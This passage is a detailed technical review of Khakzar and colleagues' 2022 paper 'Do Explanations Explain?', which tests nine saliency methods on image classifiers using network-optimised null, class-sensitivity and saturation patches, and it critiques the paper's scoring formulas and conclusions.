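# "Do Explanations Explain? Model Knows Best" (Khakzar et al., CVPR 2022): testing saliency methods with features made by the network itself

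## What problem does the paper address?

*Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) is a computer-vision paper about methods for showing which parts of an image a neural network used to classify it. Ashkan Khakzar, Pedram Khorsandi and Nassir Navab of the Technical University of Munich wrote it with Rozhin Nobahari of Mila, the AI institute in Quebec. They tested nine of these methods and found that most either mark image regions as important when they have no effect on the network's output or give much the same explanation for two different outputs. They report that only three (GradCAM, IBA and Extremal Perturbation) avoid both faults.

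A network might give a photograph of a Persian cat on a sofa a score of 0.9 for the class "Persian cat". Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to that 0.9. These parts, or features, can be single pixels or larger regions such as an ear or a sofa cushion. A saliency map shows the scores as an image, with brighter pixels for higher scores. An attribution is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network used, whether or not it looks sensible to a person. If the network recognises Persian cats by the sofas they tend to lie on, a faithful map highlights the sofa.

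Measuring a feature's contribution requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) explain in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that when people blame an outcome on some cause, they implicitly compare it with a case where the cause is absent. For a network, the stand-in for absence is the baseline, a reference input whose values replace those of a "removed" feature. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition, while Khakzar and colleagues use random noise.

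A coalition is a subset of the features that is present while the others sit at the baseline. With just an ear and whiskers there are four coalitions: neither, the ear alone, the whiskers alone, and both. Suppose the network's scores for these are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. What is the ear worth? If it comes first it raises the score by 0.3, and if it comes after the whiskers it raises it by 0.4. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game among its players, is the average over all the orders in which the features could arrive. So the ear gets 0.35 and the whiskers get 0.55. For a set $N$ of $n$ features, where $v(S)$ is the score for coalition $S$, the value of feature $i$ is

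$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. There are $2^n$ coalitions, so the exact calculation quickly becomes impractical as $n$ grows. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 20 features, while even a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels.

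### The nine methods

Four of the methods send a signal backwards through the network, from the output to the pixels. The simplest, Gradient, was used by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They ranked pixels by the size of the derivative of the class score, because the pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to move the score most. Gradient takes a single backward pass, but it can miss important inputs where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$, then stays flat. The gradient at $x=2$ is therefore zero, so the method assigns $x$ no importance even though $x$ alone produced the rise.

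Their own method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients at all points on a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the image $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

GuidedBackProp changes the backward pass. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) block negative gradients at every ReLU unit, in addition to the gradients an ordinary backward pass would block there. The resulting pictures are much cleaner, but the values that reach the pixels are no longer a true gradient, as they note. DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) present in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is an attempt to get Shapley values with little computation. It computes them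 for small components of the network and combines them on the way back to the input, using rules from DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

GradCAM, GradCAM++ and FullGrad use the network's inner layers. A convolutional network produces stacks of feature maps, which are grids showing where in the image a pattern appears. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score across it, adds them together and keeps the positive part. These maps are small (14 by 14 in VGG, a widely used classifier), so the result is blurry. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Grad-CAM++* that the plain average gives too little weight to patterns that cover a small area. In their toy example, three feature maps respond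 to the same class but get weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80 only because the patterns differ in size. GradCAM++ instead weights the positive gradients position by position, so that a second dog in the picture still shows up clearly. FullGrad, introduced in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019), splits the output into sensitivity to the input and sensitivity to each neuron, then combines these into one map.

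According to Khakzar and colleagues, Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region of the image that is enough by itself to preserve the prediction. Information bottleneck attribution (IBA) instead replaces features inside the network with noise and keeps the smallest region that still carries the predictive information.

### Disagreement

These methods produce different maps for the same prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which GuidedBackProp gives nearly the same map for "tiger cat" and "boxer", while GradCAM highlights the cat for one and the dog for the other. Sarpong and Commey cite a broader study by Krishna and colleagues, which compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both ranked the features identically.

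Khakzar and colleagues ask which explanation to trust, and they leave open that several might be correct and show different aspects of the problem. Explanations can indeed differ without any of them being mistaken. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number all along the path. The Shapley value gives half to each, because neither can raise the minimum while the other is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". The choice of baseline can matter as much as the choice of method. For the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, Sarpong and Commey calculate that Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly from a baseline of $(0,0)$ but gives all of it to $x_2$ from a baseline of $(1,0)$.

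Sarpong and Commey go further and call disagreement mathematically unavoidable, citing a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements together. That conclusion doesn't quite seem to follow, because the methods could all give up the same requirement and agree. It is also hard to think of a question about the class "boxer" that the map for "tiger cat" would answer correctly, unless the network uses the same features for both, and nobody knows whether it does on an ordinary photograph.

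The practical worry is that a saliency map can look right without showing what the network relies on. Khakzar's doctoral thesis, *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation* (2023), which includes the 2022 paper as a chapter, describes a method that highlights the lungs in a chest X-ray. A clinician may find this reassuring even though the method is only picking out whatever stands out in the image and the network is relying on something clinically irrelevant.

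### Earlier ways of checking an explanation

Many early papers compared the saliency map with a box that a person had drawn around the object. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if the brightest point of its map falls on the object, and its accuracy is the share of hits. Selvaraju and colleagues used a version of this for GradCAM. But the box marks what a person finds important, and the comparison assumes that the network relies on the same thing. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a network may recognise a butterfly partly by the leaf under it, and a method that correctly highlights the leaf then gets a lower score. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had the same reservation about boxes, and Khakzar and colleagues call the assumption crude.

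Pixel removal tests a saliency map without relying on human judgement. The tester deletes the pixels that the map ranks highest and compares the drop in the network's score with the drop from deleting random pixels. However, the deleted pixels must be replaced with something. If they are replaced with black, the image may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score can fall for that reason alone. Black pixels also can't hide an object that is already black. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the artefacts of an altered image from a misbehaving network or a misbehaving attribution method. Khakzar accepts this problem in his thesis but still considers the test informative, because the deleted pixels did affect the output, whatever the reason.

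In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain to avoid testing networks on unfamiliar images. They delete the top-ranked pixels from every training image, train the network again from scratch and measure how much accuracy it loses. Retraining makes the altered images familiar, but it also produces a different network. Khakzar points out in his thesis that the method therefore measures whether a network can generalise from the remaining pixels, rather than how deleting pixels changes the original network's output. The two can easily differ. Suppose the original network recognises cats by their whiskers, and a saliency map correctly highlights them. If a network retrained on cats without whiskers learns to use their ears, it stays accurate and the map scores badly. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually use the method on small datasets.

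Synthetic data gives the tester more control. CLEVR-XAI, a 2020 benchmark by Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek, builds on a program that generates scenes of simple shapes, so the tester knows which objects determine the right answer. The thesis gives the example of a network that learns the label "red rectangle" from images containing one. A good attribution method should then highlight the rectangle. Khakzar likes this idea a good deal, but points out that the network may have learned to use only the edges, the colour near the edges, or one part of the shape. The tester knows which features could determine the label, but not which ones the network uses. A method that always highlights every object in the scene looks suspicious on such a test, but finer judgements are unreliable.

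In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a much cruder test, one of what they called sanity checks. They replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones and looked at whether the map changed. It should change, because the network no longer computes the same thing, but for many methods it did not. In the same year Weili Nie and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that GuidedBackProp behaves this way because it largely reconstructs the image. Failing this test is a serious problem for a method, but passing is much weaker evidence, because a map can depend on the parameters and still point to the wrong pixels.

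### Why removal is not enough, and why axioms aren't either

The removal tests define a feature as important if removing it changes the output. Khakzar's thesis gives a simple counterexample. Suppose the network gives the Persian cat its full score of 0.9 when it finds either the ear or the whiskers. Covering just one of them leaves the score unchanged, so by this definition both are as unimportant as the sofa cushion, even though the network must be using at least one of them.

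The Shapley value handles this case well. Whichever of the two comes first in an ordering brings the whole 0.9 and the other adds nothing, so on average each gets 0.45, and the cushion gets zero. What recommends this answer is a set of axioms, meaning properties that any reasonable scoring ought to have. Shapley's are these:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the whole change in output from the baseline.
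- Symmetry: two interchangeable features get the same score.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Linearity: if one output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. For the cat, the null-player axiom gives the cushion zero, efficiency leaves 0.9 for the ear and whiskers to share, and symmetry divides it equally. (The thesis credits the null-player axiom with ruling out zeros for the ear and whiskers. That is a slip, since this axiom can only ever force a score to *be* zero.)

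Khakzar and colleagues object that even when a method is proven to satisfy the axioms, the proof may not apply to the version people run. For example, Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness theorem is about exact Shapley values, but DeepSHAP approximates them by assuming that the input features are independent and the model is linear. Neither assumption holds, because neighbouring pixels depend on one another and deep networks are nonlinear. FullGrad has a similar gap. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that the full decomposition has two properties, but they also prove that no saliency map can have both, so the map that users look at is an approximation without the guarantee.

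Proofs can also overlook conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) give new characterisations of Integrated Gradients in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, noting that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that it is the only method of its kind. Khakzar stresses in his thesis that even an exact Shapley value depends on how one divides the image, because the value of a block of pixels is not in general the sum of the values of its pixels.

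Khakzar and colleagues want to test by experiment whether saliency methods, as people use them, satisfy the axioms. They need images in which they already know which features affect a particular network's output, so they make these images by using that network to optimise patches of pixels.

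## How does the test work?

Khakzar and colleagues start with a network trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and they never change its weights. They take an image of random noise and mark out one or two patches on it. An optimiser then adjusts the patches until they have a prescribed effect on the network's output, such as raising the score for "Persian cat" while leaving the score for "boxer" unchanged. The researchers can add or remove a patch and read the score, so they know what it does to this particular network.

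Random pixels carry no information about the class, but Khakzar explains in his thesis that they can still change the output, because the network has never seen anything like them. A block of random pixels therefore can't simply be pasted in and declared irrelevant, although that would be much less work. The only way to know that a patch has no effect on a network is to test it on that network.

The optimisation comes from feature visualisation, in which researchers generate images that strongly activate a chosen neuron to see what it responds to. Khakzar and colleagues add terms that prevent the patch from having certain other effects.

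### The four set-ups

$X$ is the noise image, $X_{\{f\}}$ is the same image with patch $f$ on it, and $\Phi_a$ is the network's score for class $a$. The optimiser makes each patch activate its intended class by minimising a basic loss $\mathcal{L}^a_f$. This loss can be $-\Phi_a(X_{\{f\}})$, which pushes the score as high as possible, or a cross-entropy loss that steers the score towards a chosen constant $c$.

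$\Phi_a$ seems to be the raw score, before the softmax that turns the scores for all classes into probabilities, since the appendix applies a softmax to it separately. This matters because, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *AttributionLab*, evidence for other classes counts against the target class after a softmax. If a cat patch had already brought "Persian cat" to a probability of 0.9, a second patch could hardly make "boxer" likely without lowering the cat's probability. The raw scores for both classes can be high at once.

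**Null feature.** The image gets two patches, $f_a$ for class $a$ (say "Persian cat") and $f_{null}$ for class $b$ ("boxer"). The optimiser solves two problems side by side:

$$\min_{f_a}\; \mathcal{L}^a_{f_a}$$

$$\min_{f_{null}}\; \mathcal{L}^b_{f_{null}} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_a,f_{null}\}})-\Phi_a(X_{\{f_a\}})\big)^2 + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{null}\}})-\Phi_a(X)\big)^2$$

The first line makes the cat patch raise the cat score. In the second line, the first term makes the other patch, called the null patch, raise the boxer score. The two squared terms penalise any effect it has on the cat score, one for each coalition it can join: the cat patch, or noise alone. A saliency map for "Persian cat" should then ignore the null patch. But the network still responds strongly to this patch, so a method that highlights whatever the network responds to, regardless of class, will highlight it.

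**Class sensitivity with one patch.** The only patch activates class $a$ and should be null for class $b$:

$$\min_{f_a}\; \mathcal{L}^a_{f_a} + \big(\Phi_b(X_{\{f_a\}})-\Phi_b(X)\big)^2$$

The patch is the only thing on the image, so there is only one coalition, and one penalty covers it. The saliency map should highlight the patch for "Persian cat" but not for "boxer".

**Class sensitivity with two patches.** Each patch activates its own class and should make no difference to the other class:

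$$\min_{f_a}\; \mathcal{L}^a_{f_a} + \big(\Phi_b(X_{\{f_a,f_b\}})-\Phi_b(X_{\{f_b\}})\big)^2$$

$$\min_{f_b}\; \mathcal{L}^b_{f_b} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_a,f_b\}})-\Phi_a(X_{\{f_a\}})\big)^2$$

The highlighted patch should switch when the class being explained switches. This set-up is looser than the null-feature one because it checks each patch only while the other is present. Suppose the boxer score is 0 on plain noise, 0.3 with the cat patch alone, 0.9 with the boxer patch alone and 0.9 with both. The penalty is zero because adding the cat patch to the boxer patch doesn't change the score. But the cat patch's Shapley value for "boxer" is the average of 0.3 and 0, which is 0.15, so a correct map for "boxer" would give the cat patch a little credit. Khakzar and colleagues allow for this by describing each patch only as the "dominantly" contributing one for its class.

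**Feature saturation.** Both patches activate the same class, and either one should be enough:

$$\min_{f_{a1}}\; \mathcal{L}^a_{f_{a1}} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a1},f_{a2}\}})-\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a2}\}})\big)^2$$

$$\min_{f_{a2}}\; \mathcal{L}^a_{f_{a2}} + \big(\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a1},f_{a2}\}})-\Phi_a(X_{\{f_{a1}\}})\big)^2$$

Here the basic loss pushes the score toward the constant $c$ instead of as high as possible. The penalties discourage any change in the score when one patch is removed and the other stays. If both penalties reach zero, the score is the same with the first patch, the second patch or both, as it was for the cat's ear and whiskers. The two patches are then interchangeable, so the symmetry axiom requires them to get equal credit.

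### Getting the optimisation to work

An optimiser that sets every pixel separately tends to get stuck in poor solutions. Khakzar and colleagues avoid this with the deep image prior, a technique that Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky published in 2018. A second, initially untrained network turns a fixed random input into the patch, and the optimiser adjusts this network's weights instead of the pixels. The classifier's weights stay fixed. Even an untrained network of this type tends to produce images with some of the low-level regularities of photographs, so the patches look a bit like the class they activate. The test doesn't need this resemblance, but it makes the pictures easier to understand.

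During the optimisation they also move the patch around the image, because otherwise it might have the right effect only in one place, such as the top left corner.

The harder problem is that the loss terms compete. A patch that activates "boxer" very strongly will probably also disturb the cat score. Khakzar and colleagues begin by simply maximising each patch's own class, and then balance the terms with a weighting scheme from Guo, Haque and colleagues, in *Dynamic Task Prioritization for Multitask Learning*. That scheme was meant for training one network on several tasks. It tracks a success measure $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 for each task, such as accuracy, and multiplies the task's loss by

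$$-(1-\bar\kappa)^{\gamma}\log\bar\kappa,$$

where $\bar\kappa$ is a moving average and $\gamma$ sets how quickly easy tasks lose weight. With $\gamma=1$, a task at 0.3 gets about 80 times the weight of a task at 0.9, so most of the effort goes to whatever is going badly.

It is not clear how this carries over to the patches. For the basic loss, Khakzar and colleagues set $\kappa$ to the softmax probability of the target class, which goes up as the patch succeeds. For the penalties they use

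$$\kappa = \tanh\!\left(\frac{|\Phi_{with}-\Phi_{without}|}{\min(|\Phi_{with}|,\,|\Phi_{without}|)}\right),$$

where the two scores are those with and without the patch in question. This goes up as the patch *fails* to be null. They average both over time, starting from 0.5 and giving the newest value a weight of 0.1, and according to the appendix they multiply each term by its average. Read literally, that gives the penalties more weight when they are going badly, which is sensible, but it also gives the basic loss more weight when it is going well. Putting both measures into the formula from Guo and colleagues fixes the basic loss and reverses the penalties. The printed description is probably missing a step. This shouldn't matter much for the results, because Khakzar and colleagues check the finished patches directly.

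### Scoring the maps

For the null-feature experiment, Khakzar and colleagues generate 1,000 images with randomly chosen classes, score each saliency map and report the average score. Below, $S_a$ is the saliency map for class $a$.

They describe the **null-feature score** as the attribution given to the null patch relative to all the attribution in the map, and lower is better. The printed formula is

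$$\frac{\sum_{f_a} S_a}{\sum S_a},$$

which can't be right, because $f_a$ is the patch that *does* contribute. Suppose the map for "Persian cat" gives 6 units to the cat patch, 2 to the null patch and 2 to the noise around them. By the description the score should be 2/10, or 0.2. By the formula it is 6/10, and it gets worse as the map gets better. The same formula appears in the preprint, the published paper and the thesis.

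A simpler explanation than a misprinted subscript, with $f_{null}$ intended, is that the reported score is the ratio of the null patch to the contributing patch, here 2/6 or 0.33. FullGrad scores 1.00 and DeepSHAP scores 1.03. As a ratio, FullGrad's score means that it treats the two patches alike. As a share of the total, it would mean that FullGrad on average gives everything to the null patch and nothing to the cat patch or the noise, although negative scores elsewhere in the image could also push a share that high. The preprint also says that the metric considers only the features and not the background, which doesn't fit a total over the whole map. (The published version adds that the background serves "only for scaling".) The ratio reading is an inference from the text and the numbers. If it is right, a score of 0.5 means that the null patch gets half as much as the contributing patch,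 not half of everything.

The **two-patch class-sensitivity score** measures how much the maps for the two classes overlap:

$$\frac{\sum_{p}\min\big(S_a(p),\,S_b(p)\big)}{\sum_{p\in f_a}S_a(p)+\sum_{p\in f_b}S_b(p)}$$

$p$ stands for a pixel, and the sum in the numerator covers the pixels of both patches. A lower score is again better. Two identical maps score 1, and maps that switch completely from one patch to the other score 0. Suppose each patch is a single pixel, the cat map gives 8 to the cat patch and 2 to the boxer patch, and the boxer map gives them 1 and 9. The smaller values are 1 and 2, so the score is (1 + 2)/(8 + 9) = 3/17, or about 0.18. If the maps switch the wrong way round, with the cat map favouring the boxer patch by 9 to 1 and the boxer map favouring the cat patch by 9 to 1, the score is 2/2 = 1, the worst possible.

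The two-patch score has a weakness with noisy maps because it takes the minimum pixel by pixel. Suppose each patch has two pixels. The cat map gives them 4 and 0 in both patches, and the boxer map gives them 0 and 4 in both patches. Neither map distinguishes between the patches, but the minimum is zero at every pixel, so the method gets a perfect score. The appendix reprinted in Khakzar's thesis criticises an earlier test by Leon Sixt and colleagues for the same weakness, because it rated Gradient as class-sensitive when only the noise in the map had shifted. The appendix presents the new method as avoiding this problem, but the score as printed does not avoid it unless the maps were smoothed first. Methods with grainy maps may therefore score better than they should.

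To compute the **one-patch class-sensitivity score**, Khakzar and colleagues divide the average attribution inside the patch by the average outside it, once for each of the two classes. They then correlate the two ratios, presumably across the generated images, since one image gives only one pair. A high correlation is supposed to mean that the method highlights the same patch for both classes, so a lower correlation is better.

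But correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose that over three images the ratios are 4, 6 and 8 for the class that the patch activates and 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for the class it should not affect. The correlation is 1, the worst score, although the second map gives the patch at most 1.2 times as much as the noise. If the ratios are instead 5, 6 and 7 for the first class and 6, 5 and 6 for the second, the correlation is 0, which counts as a good score, although the second map gives the irrelevant patch five or six times as much as the noise. A flawless method would give the patch nothing for the second class in any image, so the ratio for that class would never vary and the correlation would be undefined.

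The **saturation score** has the same problem. It is the correlation between the attributions given to the first and second patches, and this time higher is better because both should get equal credit. If the patches get (3,1), (6,2) and (9,3) in three images, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the first patch always gets three times as much as the second.

The opposite error looks worse to me than this one on paper, since it penalises the right answer.

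Suppose a method satisfies the efficiency axiom and its attributions to the two patches total 10 in every image. A nearly constant total is realistic because the set-up steers the output towards a constant. If the attributions are (5.1, 4.9), (4.9, 5.1) and (5.2, 4.8), they are nearly equal in every image, but their correlation is −1. The correlation is also −1 if the method assigns all 10 units to one patch, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. Dividing the smaller attribution by the larger would have measured equality directly, giving 0.33 for each pair in the first example and more than 0.9 for each of the nearly equal pairs.

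### Does the optimisation guarantee anything?

Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework "guarantees" that the null feature does not contribute. A squared penalty can't guarantee this by itself, because the optimiser minimises the sum of all the terms. Suppose a change to the null patch raises the boxer score by 1 and shifts the cat score by 0.5. With equal weights and no earlier shift, the basic loss falls by 1 and the penalty rises by only 0.5 (0.25 for each of the two coalitions), so the optimiser will make the change.

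A check in the published paper gives the claim some support. After each epoch, or round of optimisation, Khakzar et al. remove the patches and measure how the output changes, and they continue optimising until the effect falls below a threshold. They don't give the threshold, but they report the leftover effects over 1,000 samples. On average, removing a patch that should make no difference changes the output by 0.0712 of its value in the null-feature, saturation and two-patch set-ups, and by 0.0649 in the one-patch set-up.

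The null patches are only approximately null, with an effect of about 7% of the whole output. This effect can be a larger share of what the other patch contributes, because the whole output includes the noise baseline. If the cat score is 4 on plain noise and 10 with the cat patch, the cat patch adds 6, and a leftover effect of 0.7 is nearly 12% of that. The averages have no measure of spread, and one number covers three different set-ups, so the effect may be a good deal larger for some images.

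A faithful method could therefore give a "null" patch perhaps a tenth as much credit as the contributing patch, so small differences between methods near the bottom of the scale mean little. The average contribution of the "null" patches is too small to explain scores close to 1.

Zhang and colleagues, including Khakzar, later listed the 2022 paper among works that do not guarantee that the network uses the intended features, and they set their own networks' weights by hand. This criticism fits tests that train a network on synthetic data, such as CLEVR-XAI, better than it fits the patch test, in which the network learns nothing new and the researchers measure each patch's effect on it. But they know that effect only approximately, and only for the whole patch, not for the pixels inside it.

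Khakzar is more careful in his thesis, where he writes that the test can show that a method breaks an axiom but cannot prove that it satisfies one. For example, a method might ignore 1,000 null patches on noise but still highlight an irrelevant sofa cushion in a photograph.

The preprint has a short limitations section that the published version drops. In it, Khakzar and colleagues say the loss terms are hard to balance, and that they had to tune the settings as well as use the weighting scheme. The optimisation also takes time, although one only has to set up the framework once. Finally, more patches mean more interactions to control. This is probably the most serious limitation, because a null patch needs a penalty for every coalition it could join, and each additional patch doubles the number of coalitions. A null patch needs two penalties when there are two patches in total, 16 when there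 are five and 512 when there are ten.

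## Which methods failed, and are the failures real?

Khakzar and colleagues ran the nine methods on their generated images and got the scores below. The rows are ordered by null-feature score, an average over 1,000 images.

| Method | Null feature (lower is better) | Class sensitivity, one patch (lower is better) | Class sensitivity, two patches (lower is better) | Saturation (higher is better) |
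|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal Perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| GuidedBackProp | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
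| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

On the null feature test, Extremal Perturbation, GradCAM and IBA are well ahead of the rest. The order of these three means little because the null patches are only approximately null. If the score is read as a ratio, FullGrad and DeepSHAP give the two patches about equal credit. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that these two, along with Gradient and GuidedBackProp, highlight every feature in the image. They attribute DeepSHAP's result to backpropagation and FullGrad's to the gradients in early layers, but they didn't test either explanation separately. A method that highlights every feature can look good on a photograph with only one object, because the only region that strongly activates the network is also the right one.

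The scores in the two-patch test are easier to read as shares of credit. If a method gives a share $s$ of the credit to the right patch and the rest to the other patch, spread evenly over the pixels, its score is $(1-s)/s$. Under that assumption, Extremal Perturbation gives the right patch 96% of the credit, GradCAM 85%, IBA 84%, Integrated Gradients 74%, DeepSHAP 66%, GuidedBackProp 64% and FullGrad 52%. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that many methods give "roughly equivalent explanations for different outputs", but in this test that describes only FullGrad. The other methods' explanations do change with the output, though grainy maps may make some of these methods look better than they are.

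In the one-patch experiment, GradCAM does best (0.050) and IBA comes second (0.295), while the other scores run from 0.684 to 0.979. Extremal Perturbation gets 0.759, exactly the same score as Integrated Gradients. The match could be a coincidence or a copying mistake, but Khakzar and colleagues also describe Extremal Perturbation as picking the same patch for both classes. They suggest that removal-based methods may converge on the only predictive feature in the image, even if it predicts another class.

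That seems plausible for a method that has to return some region. Noise contains very little evidence for "boxer", and the cat patch is only approximately null for that class. When the patch slightly raises the boxer score, it may actually be the best region available, so some of this failure could come from the imperfect patches.

GuidedBackProp has by far the best score on the saturation test (0.703), but this doesn't mean it divides credit fairly. It also highlights null patches, and its scores for the two classes rise and fall together when there is only one patch. A method that highlights every patch will highlight both patches in this test. Khakzar and colleagues make the same argument and advise caution in reading the test.

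Extremal Perturbation scores low (−0.680) because it searches for the smallest sufficient region. Adding the second patch would make the region larger without improving anything, so the method usually selects only one. This breaks the symmetry axiom, but it correctly identifies a region that is enough for the prediction.

If a chest X-ray shows two signs of a disease, a map that highlights only one of them leaves out evidence a doctor may want. In his thesis, Khakzar describes Inverse IBA, a variant of IBA that looks for the fewest features whose removal changes the classification. If either of two patches were enough for the classification, Inverse IBA would have to remove both to change it.

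Khakzar and colleagues write that the other methods mostly credit both patches. They don't discuss GradCAM++, which scored −0.571, nearly as low as Extremal Perturbation. FullGrad's score is also negative, but it may well be giving the patches nearly equal credit, since correlation doesn't measure whether the two amounts are equal.

### Conclusions that don't match the scores

In their conclusion, Khakzar and colleagues say that three methods, including Extremal Perturbation, have neither fault. But Extremal Perturbation is class-sensitive only with two patches. With one patch, it scores worse than plain Gradient. They acknowledge in their discussion that only GradCAM "prevails" in the one-patch test, but leave this out of the conclusion.

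Khakzar and colleagues also conclude that IBA and GradCAM++ satisfy the axioms only at the network's final layer. Both methods can use earlier layers, which produce sharper maps, so the researchers tested them at four depths of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Layer 1 is closest to the image, and lower scores are better.

| Method and test | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
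| IBA, null feature | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, two patches | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
| IBA, one patch | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |
| GradCAM++, null feature | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
| GradCAM++, two patches | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| GradCAM++, one patch | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |

IBA does better at layer 3 than at layer 4 on two of the three tests. The difference on the null feature is tiny, but on the one-patch test layer 4 is the worst layer. Even at layer 1, IBA's null-feature score of 0.315 is better than GradCAM++'s score at any layer. Khakzar and colleagues never say what score satisfies an axiom, so it is unclear why 0.211 should pass and 0.315 should fail.

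GradCAM++ improves a lot at layer 4 on two of the tests, but it still gives the null patch almost half as much credit as the contributing patch. Elsewhere in the paper, Khakzar and colleagues list it among the methods that fail, which contradicts the claim that it satisfies the axioms at the final layer.

The paper's advice to use these methods on deep layers is reasonable for GradCAM++, but for IBA, layer 3 looks at least as good. The drawback of deep layers is that they produce very coarse maps. *CAMERAS*, a 2021 paper on sharper saliency maps, already gave the class-insensitivity of early layers as the reason researchers had to use low-resolution maps.

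*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) introduces RefineCAM, which aims to produce maps that are both sharp and class-sensitive. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, deep layers typically give maps of 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, while a shallow layer may give 56 by 56. RefineCAM enlarges the maps from a shallow layer and every deeper layer it uses to the size of the image, then multiplies them pixel by pixel. An irrelevant patch with 0.8 in the shallow map and 0.2 in a deep map ends up with 0.16, while a relevant patch with 0.9 in both ends up with 0.81.

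On the RefineCAM paper's own composite quality score, where higher is better, RefineCAM raised GradCAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 on a small ResNet but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 on Swin-Tiny, a transformer network. The paper doesn't include the patch test. RefineCAM multiplies maps together, so it can't restore a region that one of them missed, and it wouldn't help a method that ignores one of two sufficient patches.

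### Does GradCAM have an easier job?

GradCAM normally explains only the last step of the network, from the final feature maps to the class score, while Gradient and Integrated Gradients explain the whole network, starting from the pixels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) call GradCAM's task significantly easier and find that the gaps between some methods vanish when all of them work on the same layer. In their preprint, Khakzar and colleagues wrote that GradCAM "is not comparable" to the gradient methods for this reason, but the published version omits that sentence.

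The advantage may be even larger than this suggests. According to Khakzar's thesis, GradCAM treats everything above its chosen layer as linear, an approximation that becomes less accurate as the number of layers above it grows. But a standard ResNet has only an average and one linear layer after its final feature maps, so the approximation is exact there. Apart from a constant, the cat score is the average of GradCAM's map before the method drops the negative values.

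Suppose a null patch affects only the map cells beneath it. Adding the patch doesn't change the cat score, so it can't change the total in those cells. GradCAM then gives the patch about as much credit as it gave the noise that was there before, and passes the null-feature test almost automatically. In practice, GradCAM can still fail, because a deep cell responds to a wide area of the image and dropping negative values can leave some positive credit behind.

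Low resolution probably worsens GradCAM's score. A 7-by-7 map of a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide, so credit can easily spill from one patch to its neighbour. Khakzar and colleagues suggest this is why GradCAM's null-feature score is not even lower.

The objection explains why GradCAM does well, but not the whole ranking. GradCAM++ at the same final layer has a null-feature score of 0.452, more than three times GradCAM's, probably because it uses only positive gradients. If a feature map counts against "Persian cat", GradCAM subtracts it, but GradCAM++ just leaves it out. IBA does fairly well even at layer 1, and Extremal Perturbation has the best null-feature score even though it works on the image itself. Working on the last layer is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a method to pass.

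### Null compared with what?

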